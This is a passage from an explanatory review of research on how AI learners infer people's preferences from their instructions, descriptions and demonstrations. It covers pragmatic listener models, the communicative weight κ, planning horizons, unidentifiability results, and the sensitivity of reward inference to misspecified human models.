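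*How to talk so AI will learn* also reports an experiment in which 99 people each advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. Each tourist's itinerary had one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones, for horizons of 1, 2 and 4. People favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when he had more. The change was large between one patch and two, and much smaller between two and four (p = .04).

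Sumers and colleagues gave the 2,772 utterances to simulated tourists and calculated how much reward each tourist could then expect from an average patch. A tourist with perfect knowledge could expect 1.75, and one picking at random could expect 0.

| How the tourist interprets the guide | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
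| Knows the horizon from the itinerary | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Even the tourists who assumed a fixed horizon did better than the literal tourist on average across the three itineraries. This result is more encouraging for pragmatic learners than the tests on the coloured tiles. But the literal tourist is a weaker baseline than the literal robot in those tests. When he hears "take the spotted red one", he learns nothing about the reward function, whereas standard IRL would infer that the spotted red mushroom is probably the best in the patch. The tourist who assumes a horizon of 1 does make this inference, but he also treats descriptions as if the guide meant them only for the visible patch. A literal robot that interpreted both instructions and descriptions sensibly might come closer to the pragmatic tourists.

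Compared with a literal reading, inferring the horizon raised the expected reward by 0.42 for each instruction but lowered it by 0.07 for each description. By these figures, a tourist who read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.98. The pragmatic reading did worse on descriptions because the model predicts that guides will exaggerate, as in the table of utterances above, but people almost always gave the true value.

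The advantage also shrank once the tourists could learn from experience. Over 25 further picks, a tourist who had heard nothing scored 12.14 points below perfect play, the literal tourist 10.23 below, and the one who inferred the horizon 9.55 below.

### How w, the horizon and κ differ

The mushroom experiment is good evidence that the balance is not a fixed trait, since the same people changed how they spoke when the itinerary changed. Because the instructions told them to consider the itinerary, the experiment shows that people can adjust when prompted to think ahead, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

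How far ahead people look seems to explain much of the change from one situation to another, but people also differ from each other. Three of the 99 people gave only instructions, three gave only descriptions, and the rest varied in how they mixed the two. A modeller would still need a parameter like κ to capture these differences. The tourist who inferred the horizon also did slightly better than the one who knew it, which Sumers and colleagues take as a sign that people did not follow the theory exactly.

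A longer horizon sometimes has the same effect as a larger κ. Suppose each later booking is worth 3 points more to a traveller if the assistant is certain of her true reward function than if it assigns that function zero probability, and that the extra points increase in proportion to the probability. An utterance that raises this probability by Δb then gains her 3 · (H − 1) · Δb points over the later bookings. With a horizon of 5, the gain is 12 · Δb, so she will speak just like somebody with a κ of 12.

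This stops working when some true beliefs are more useful than others. In the mushroom game, each feature has five possible values, equally likely at first, so any true description multiplies the literal tourist's belief in the exact reward function by five. The κ model therefore gives the guide the same bonus for "spotted is +1" as for "green is +2". In the patch above, she prefers "spotted is +1" however large κ is, because it helps the tourist more now. A guide with a horizon of 4 would say "green is +2". She would gain nothing by saying "red is 0", which doesn't change what the tourist picks, but the κ model gives it the same bonus as the other two.

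The two also treat false statements differently. A guide with a horizon of 2 would gain by saying "spotted is +2", but this lowers the literal tourist's belief in the true reward function to zero, so a large κ rules it out. People's truthfulness in the experiment is therefore some evidence that they care about being accurate as well as about the tourist's score, and Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a motive for accuracy to their model. However, the attention checks may have encouraged truthfulness, since people passed them by choosing the true value.

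Unlike κ and the horizon, which add two kinds of value together, the action weight w is the probability that an utterance comes from one of two speakers, much like Milli and Dragan's mixing probability q. In the example, a perfectly consistent guide would never say "spotted is +2" if she cared only about the visible patch or only about later patches, so a mixture of the two would never say it either. A guide who weighs both aims together says it at H = 2. A fixed w also keeps the split between the two speakers the same whether a wrong booking today would cost the guide five dollars or five hundred.

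The horizon model also applies to the flight game. A traveller has six bookings ahead in the first round and only one in the last, so the present booking's share should rise from 1/6 to 1. Lin and colleagues kept w at 0.5 throughout, which corresponds to a horizon of 2. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether travellers describe less and instruct more as a game goes on.

### Combining words with actions

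In all these models, the robot hears what a person says but does not watch what she is doing at the time. A person carrying plates to the table may say "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many, because the number of plates shows how many are needed. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for such cases in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

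In one model, a person plans for herself and a robot together, follows her part of the plan with Boltzmann noise, and sometimes mentions a few of the next steps aloud. For each possible goal and plan, the robot multiplies its current belief by the probability of her latest action and the probability of her words, using a language model to estimate the second. It then does whatever has the lowest expected cost. If it hears "unlock the red door" when there are two red doors and isn't sure which gem she wants, it can choose the door that leads to more of the gems she is likely to want.

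The assistant has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise it might treat its standing still as part of her plan and conclude that she wants something she can get without help.

On 30 problems in a game of keys and doors, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both her words and her actions, 0.55 when it used only her words, and 0.31 when it used only her actions. The 100 people who judged the same problems averaged 0.67. On 25 problems in a simulated home, the assistant averaged 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone, and 0.25 with actions alone. Combining words and actions produced large gains, but the researchers wrote the problems themselves and included many ambiguous instructions that context could resolve.

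The assistant needs neither w nor κ, because the model assumes that people talk only about their current plan. This seems reasonable for "pass me the red key", but the assistant cannot interpret "I hate early starts". It also infers what the speaker wants on one occasion without learning her preferences for the next. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) addresses this second problem with an agent that recovers a person's preferences from a few demonstrations and uses them to fill in vague instructions in new scenes.

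### Language models as listeners

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, on the keys-and-doors task. It gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29. They gave it no worked examples, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

More recent work tests whether language models can update their beliefs about a person. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a version of the flight task in which a model sees which of three flights a person chose in each round and recommends one in the next.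 They compared the model's recommendations with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal assistant about as often as chance. Agreement rose to 69% after training on the person's true choices, and to 84% after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

*BayesBench* (2026) found that models could infer a user's type from their past film ratings, but did not reliably use this to predict the user's other ratings. A learner with that weakness might infer that a traveller hates early starts and still book a 6 a.m. flight.

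Both tests use choices or ratings as evidence, so neither shows whether a model can tell an instruction for today from a lasting preference. For language, *PragReST* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models struggled to infer what speakers leave unsaid, but those studies are too old to settle how well the newest models do it.

### When teacher and learner see different things

Descriptions help later only if the learner can connect the words to what it sees. In the mushroom model, the learner is assumed to be able to do this. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested what happens when the learner can't. In each of ten rounds, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only the objects' shapes and colours, and a hidden rule linked these to the objects' values. A teacher who could see the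 values then either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Half of the teachers could also see the shapes and colours. The table shows the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat didn't help on average when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see this, because the teacher only had to pick up the best objects and the learner could see what those objects had in common.

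Most of these demonstrators played as well as they could. Their own scores didn't count, so they could have picked up a worthless object to teach the learner something without losing anything, but the researchers found no clear strategy of this kind. The demonstrators therefore behaved more like literal humans than the Show group in the tile experiment did. But they had only eight seconds, which left little time for detours, and good play already taught the learner a lot.

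Learners who watched the demonstrations also learned less precise information. They tended to conclude that circles were good. Only learners whose chat teacher could see the colours gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, which was a pink circle for half of the players and a yellow circle for the rest.

Chat teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours often talked about particular objects in the round just played, as in "first one was -7". With up to nine rounds left, they had good reason to give general advice, but they couldn't describe what the good objects had in common. A learner that inferred the horizon from their messages would have concluded that they weren't thinking about later rounds.

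## Whether the balance can be recovered from behaviour

Ho and colleagues already knew what every player wanted when they fitted κ to the tile demonstrations, because they had assigned the rewards. A robot in someone's home has to infer both the person's reward function and their communicative weight from the same actions. If it gets the weight wrong, it may mistake an action meant to teach for one that shows what the person likes, or the reverse.

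### Several explanations for one detour

Part of the ambiguity is only about units. As in any Boltzmann model, a person's behaviour stays the same if we triple her rewards and divide β by three, as long as we triple κ too. We also have to rescale the rewards and β that her imagined literal observer uses in the same way, so that it draws the same conclusions. Behaviour can therefore show how κ compares with other things she cares about, such as the length of a detour, but not its absolute size.

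A more serious ambiguity arises when the woman walks over her rug on the way to the door. The detour costs her 2 points and raises a literal robot's belief that the rug is allowed from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose that stepping on the rug may also be worth x points to her for its own sake, perhaps because it is soft. With β = 1, she makes the detour with probability

logistic( x + 0.4κ − 2 )

The probability of this choice is 0.88 if she is teaching with a κ of 10 and has no feelings about the rug, if her κ is 5 and she likes the rug by 2 points, or if her κ is 0 and she likes it by 4. However often the robot sees her make this choice in the same circumstances, it learns only the sum x + 0.4κ, where x is how many points she likes the rug by.

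The tile experiment avoided this ambiguity because none of its eight candidate reward functions made a coloured tile attractive. A household robot's candidates must include reward functions that make some things attractive, because people do like some things.

κ is also hard to separate from the observer that she has in mind. If she expects the detour to raise the robot's belief by only 0.2, she needs a κ of 20 to behave as she would with a κ of 10 and an expected rise of 0.4. In the Show group, κ was correlated with how informative people expected their actions to be, which Ho and colleagues describe as a link between people's motives and their picture of the observer. But the signs of their other test results suggest that they measured informativeness by the temperature the imagined observer assumes, which is higher when the observer reads less into each action. If the correlation uses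 the same measure, it may only mean that the two parameters were standing in for each other in the fits.

### Observations that could separate them

The robot could compare what she does when it is watching with what she does when she thinks nobody is learning from her. It could also check whether she stops making the detour once it knows about the rug. The table gives the probability of the detour for three women who look identical at first. The probabilities hold if the robot considers only whether each woman minds people walking on the rug, and if she knows what it believes.

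| | Robot's belief is 0.5 | Robot's belief is 0.9 | Nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches (κ = 10, x = 0) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Does both (κ = 5, x = 2) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Likes the rug (κ = 0, x = 4) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The teacher usually walks straight to the door on the second trip, because another detour would raise the robot's belief only from 0.9 to about 0.99, which is worth less than a point to her. If the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to be the pure teacher or the pure rug-lover, seeing her cross the rug on the first trip and go straight to the door on the second raises its belief that she was teaching to 0.86. To estimate β as well, it would need to see her choose between detours of different lengths.

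Both tests are harder to carry out than they appear in the table. To record somebody who believes that nothing is learning from her, the robot would have to deceive her or use evidence from before it arrived, such as a worn path across the rug. She may also behave differently in company for reasons unrelated to teaching. If someone keeps off the grass only when the neighbours are looking, because she wants to seem considerate, a robot that compared her watched and unwatched walks would wrongly conclude that she was teaching. The tile experiment compared only different people, so it can't show how much any one demonstrator changed when somebody was going to watch.

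The other test depends on her knowing what the robot has learnt. If she thinks it is still unsure, she will keep teaching it, and the robot may conclude that she loves the rug. A woman who does love the rug may get bored of it, which would look as if she had finished teaching. But the test could also help tell a woman with a large κ from one who teaches only to get her errands done, since the second should stop sooner.

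Changing what she has to teach would also help. Each person in the tile experiment played with all eight reward functions. Someone who simply liked orange would be drawn to it even in rounds where it was dangerous, while a teacher would visit it mainly when it was safe. Outside an experiment, nobody assigns her new preferences in this way.

Another idea is to compare several people who share a reward function but differ in β. Lerner (2024) proposes this in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, for a model in which β varies from place to place, as when somebody is careful in the kitchen and careless in the hall. The probability of a path in this model depends on the product of β and the reward at each place, so one person's behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. The proposal is mainly theoretical, because Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments. It also solves only part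 of the problem, because if β can take any value at each place, doubling the rewards in the hall and halving everybody's β there leaves all their behaviour unchanged.

κ has a similar problem. Suppose that two people who live together like the rug equally but have different communicative weights. The robot can work out the difference between their weights from how often each makes the detour, but it can't work out either weight unless it knows something more, for instance that one of them isn't teaching.

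### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π completely, so more data can't help.

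For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, if a woman always walks over her rug, four explanations predict the same steps. She may be a sensible planner who likes the rug, or a teacher who wants the robot to know that walking on it is allowed. She may also hate the rug and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and take that route by reflex.

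A robot that acts on its guess can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost by not acting optimally. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The robot can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person did.

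Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every compatible pair contains a complete description of the person's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function generates it. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs add almost nothing to that description:

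- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whatever earns most at the next step, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- the same planner and reward function with both signs reversed, so that she always does what she wants least

Reversing both signs in a sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite.

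Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible planner has to specify each bias precisely. It would have to capture, for example, that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can shift what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, both across cultures and with their own earlier opinions. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would be unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

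The tests with the rug succeed only because they assume the teacher is one of a few kinds of person. A learner without that restriction could explain her behaviour by assuming that she likes the rug only when an ignorant robot is in the room. The κ model's formula, r* + κ · (b′ − b), is itself a reward function of this kind, since it depends on both the state of the world and the observer's belief. No observation can show whether her wish to be understood is one of her preferences or just part of how she pursues them.

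The designer has to decide whether the detour is something she wants done or a lesson, because the choice affects what the robot does for her. A robot that treats it as something she wants done might take the long way over the rug on every errand, while one that treats it as a lesson takes the rug only when that is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that a learner can't get from observation. They hope that a few simple assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from data. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. They may share some about communication too, since Royka and colleagues' participants largely agreed about which paths looked communicative.

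### An observer that is unsure whether someone is teaching it

Ho and colleagues' uncertain observer assigns a probability to every combination of what a person wants and whether she is literal or pedagogic, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Take the strict version of the grass example, in which a pedagogic human always crosses the grass when it is allowed. Let q, the probability that the person is pedagogic, be 0.7, with even odds that grass is forbidden. If grass is allowed, she takes the pavement with probability 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · ½ = 0.15. After seeing her on the pavement, the robot's belief that grass is forbidden is

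1 / (1 + 0.15) ≈ 0.87

This lies between the literal robot's 2/3 and the pragmatic robot's 1. The full set of beliefs is:

| | Grass forbidden | Grass allowed |
|---|---|---|
| She is pedagogic | 0.61 | 0 |
| She is literal | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The robot's belief that she is pedagogic has also fallen, from 0.70 to 0.61. If she had crossed the grass, it would have risen to 0.82.

Watching her for longer may not reveal whether she is pedagogic. If grass is forbidden, pedagogic and literal humans both take the pavement every time. The robot soon becomes sure that grass is forbidden, but its belief that she is pedagogic drifts back to 0.70 and stays there. If grass is allowed, the robot learns this from her first crossing. A pedagogic human who plans over beliefs then has nothing left to teach and can take either surface, as a literal human would. For her choices to be evidence of whether she is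 teaching, the robot must still have something to learn, and a teacher must act differently from a literal human.

The robot can still learn what she wants without learning whether she is teaching. When Ho and colleagues gave the tile demonstrations to their uncertain observer, its final belief in the true reward function was 0.23 higher for the Show group than for the Do group, while its belief that the demonstrator was teaching differed much less. With the jumpers, the Show group's demonstrations raised belief in the right answer by 0.08 for a literal observer, 0.09 for the uncertain one and 0.11 for a pragmatic one. The uncertain observer's gain again fell between the other two, though all three were similar.

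The result also depends on the value of q that the designer chooses at the start. With q = 0.2, the robot's belief that grass is forbidden would be 0.71 after one walk on the pavement, and with q = 0.95 it would be 0.98. Ho and colleagues leave open how often people really mean to communicate and how often others expect them to. They mention the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that children expect an adult who addresses them to be conveying something general and useful. That expectation makes sense for a child because adults know much more, but it may not suit a robot that mostly sees its owner hurrying to work.

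The person can help by making her intention clear. Ho and colleagues suggest that a person facing an uncertain observer has a reason to show that she is communicating before she communicates anything else. Their framework could in principle explain why people make eye contact with someone or call their name before a demonstration. A robot that recognised these cues would need to infer less from the path, but it would still have to interpret their absence, since she may teach without giving any.

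### When better prediction means worse inference

A designer cannot reliably avoid these choices by collecting demonstrations and using whichever model of people predicts them best. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring rewards, and their robot was no more accurate with their better-fitting mixture model.

The proof distinguishes two scores for a model. Predictive likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the observed behaviour, given what each person wanted. Inferential likelihood, the score a robot needs, is the probability the model assigns to what each person wanted, given the behaviour and using Bayes' rule.

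The proof uses nine observations. In the rug example, suppose three people want others to keep off the rug and six don't mind. Each person can walk round it, along its edge or straight across. Of the three who want it kept clear, two walk round and one walks along the edge. Of the six who don't mind, two walk along the edge and four walk across. The two models differ only in their predictions for people who don't mind.

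| | Round | Edge | Across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it clear, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Doesn't mind, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Doesn't mind, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times model 2's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

For inference, only the three people on the edge matter, because both models identify everybody else with certainty. Milli and Dragan give the two preferences even odds at the start. Under model 1, the edge is equally likely for both, so each of the three people contributes a half and the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under model 2, someone on the edge doesn't mind with probability 2/3. This gives 1/3 for the one person who wants the rug clear and 2/3 for each of the two who don't mind, so the inferential likelihood is

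(1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148

which is higher than model 1's, as the proof requires. (The paper prints the second factor as (2/3)³. That would give about 0.099 and contradict the claim, but its own tables give the square.)

The example depends on wrong starting odds. Six of the nine people don't mind, but both models start from even odds, and model 2's mistake about behaviour happens to offset that error. If both start from the true proportions of one third and two thirds, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 scores 0.128, so the better predictor is also better at inference. A model that describes people perfectly gives the best possible inferences on average if its starting odds are also accurate.

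No designer has such a model, though, and of two imperfect models, the one that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring preferences, even when the starting odds are right. Suppose one model predicts exactly how fast people walk but not how their route depends on what they want, and another gets that dependence right but not the speed. If speed is very predictable and routes vary a lot, the first model will predict behaviour better, but it can't be used to infer anyone's preferences.

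Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models for inferential likelihood directly, though this is harder to compute because each step requires summing over all the reward functions. It also requires demonstrations from people whose reward functions the designer already knows. Experimenters can get these demonstrations by paying people to pursue assigned rewards, but then the fitted model describes how people act when they pursue somebody else's goals.

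### How much errors in the human model matter

The woman with the rug shows how wrong a literal robot can be if it allows for likings. She takes the detour over the rug 88% of the time, so with β = 1 the robot infers that she values it 2 points more than the direct route. Apart from its value for teaching, she values it 2 points less. Seeing more such trips would make the robot more confident in its mistake. A wrong value of β does less harm in this choice. If she is noisier than the robot assumes, the robot misjudges how much she prefers the better route but still identifies that route, because she takes it more often.

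The literal robot's success on the tiles may therefore have depended partly on its list of reward functions. If that list had included likings for colours, some of the same detours could have misled it.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse how far a person may depart from a standard model before a learner draws faulty conclusions about her reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even a mild departure can lead to very large errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases, if chosen to do the most harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify conditions under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the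 human model. Under those conditions, a somewhat better model of teaching guarantees a tighter limit on the learner's error.

Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a learner benefits from assuming the right type of bias even if it gets the amount wrong. They modelled each bias by changing one part of the calculation that a rational planner uses to value actions. Changing the probabilities of what happens next produced optimism and the illusion of control, and changing the discounting produced short-sightedness. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, they measured how much probability a learner gave to the true one after up to 30 steps. When the learner knew the exact bias, every type except one modelled on loss aversion had some setting at which behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

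Suppose one driver cares a lot about speed and another doesn't. If both plan well, they both merge and stay in lane, so a learner can't tell them apart by their behaviour. If both are short-sighted, the one who cares about speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, and a learner that knows they are short-sighted can tell them apart. Teaching helps in a similar way, because people with different preferences may act differently when they are trying to be understood, even where they might act the same if they were only trying to get what they want.

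In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed only noise. By analogy, a pragmatic robot with roughly the right κ should beat a literal one when people teach, but Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot did not do so with real teachers. Perhaps real teaching differs from the κ model in more than the value of κ, whereas each simulated person had exactly one bias. Chan and colleagues chose simulation partly because researchers can't directly observe a real person's reward function, and would have to infer it using the kind of assumptions the study was meant to test.

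One response is to measure the human model's parameters in a task where the reward is known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) did this for β in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. They found that fitting β separately to each type of feedback improved the learnt rewards, even when people had systematic biases, and that overestimating people's rationality was especially harmful. A designer could calibrate κ in the same way, by having a new owner play a short teaching game with known point values. But the mushroom guides in Sumers and colleagues' experiment changed how they taught when the tourist had more patches to visit, so a κ measured in a ten-minute game may be wrong for a robot the owner expects to keep for years.
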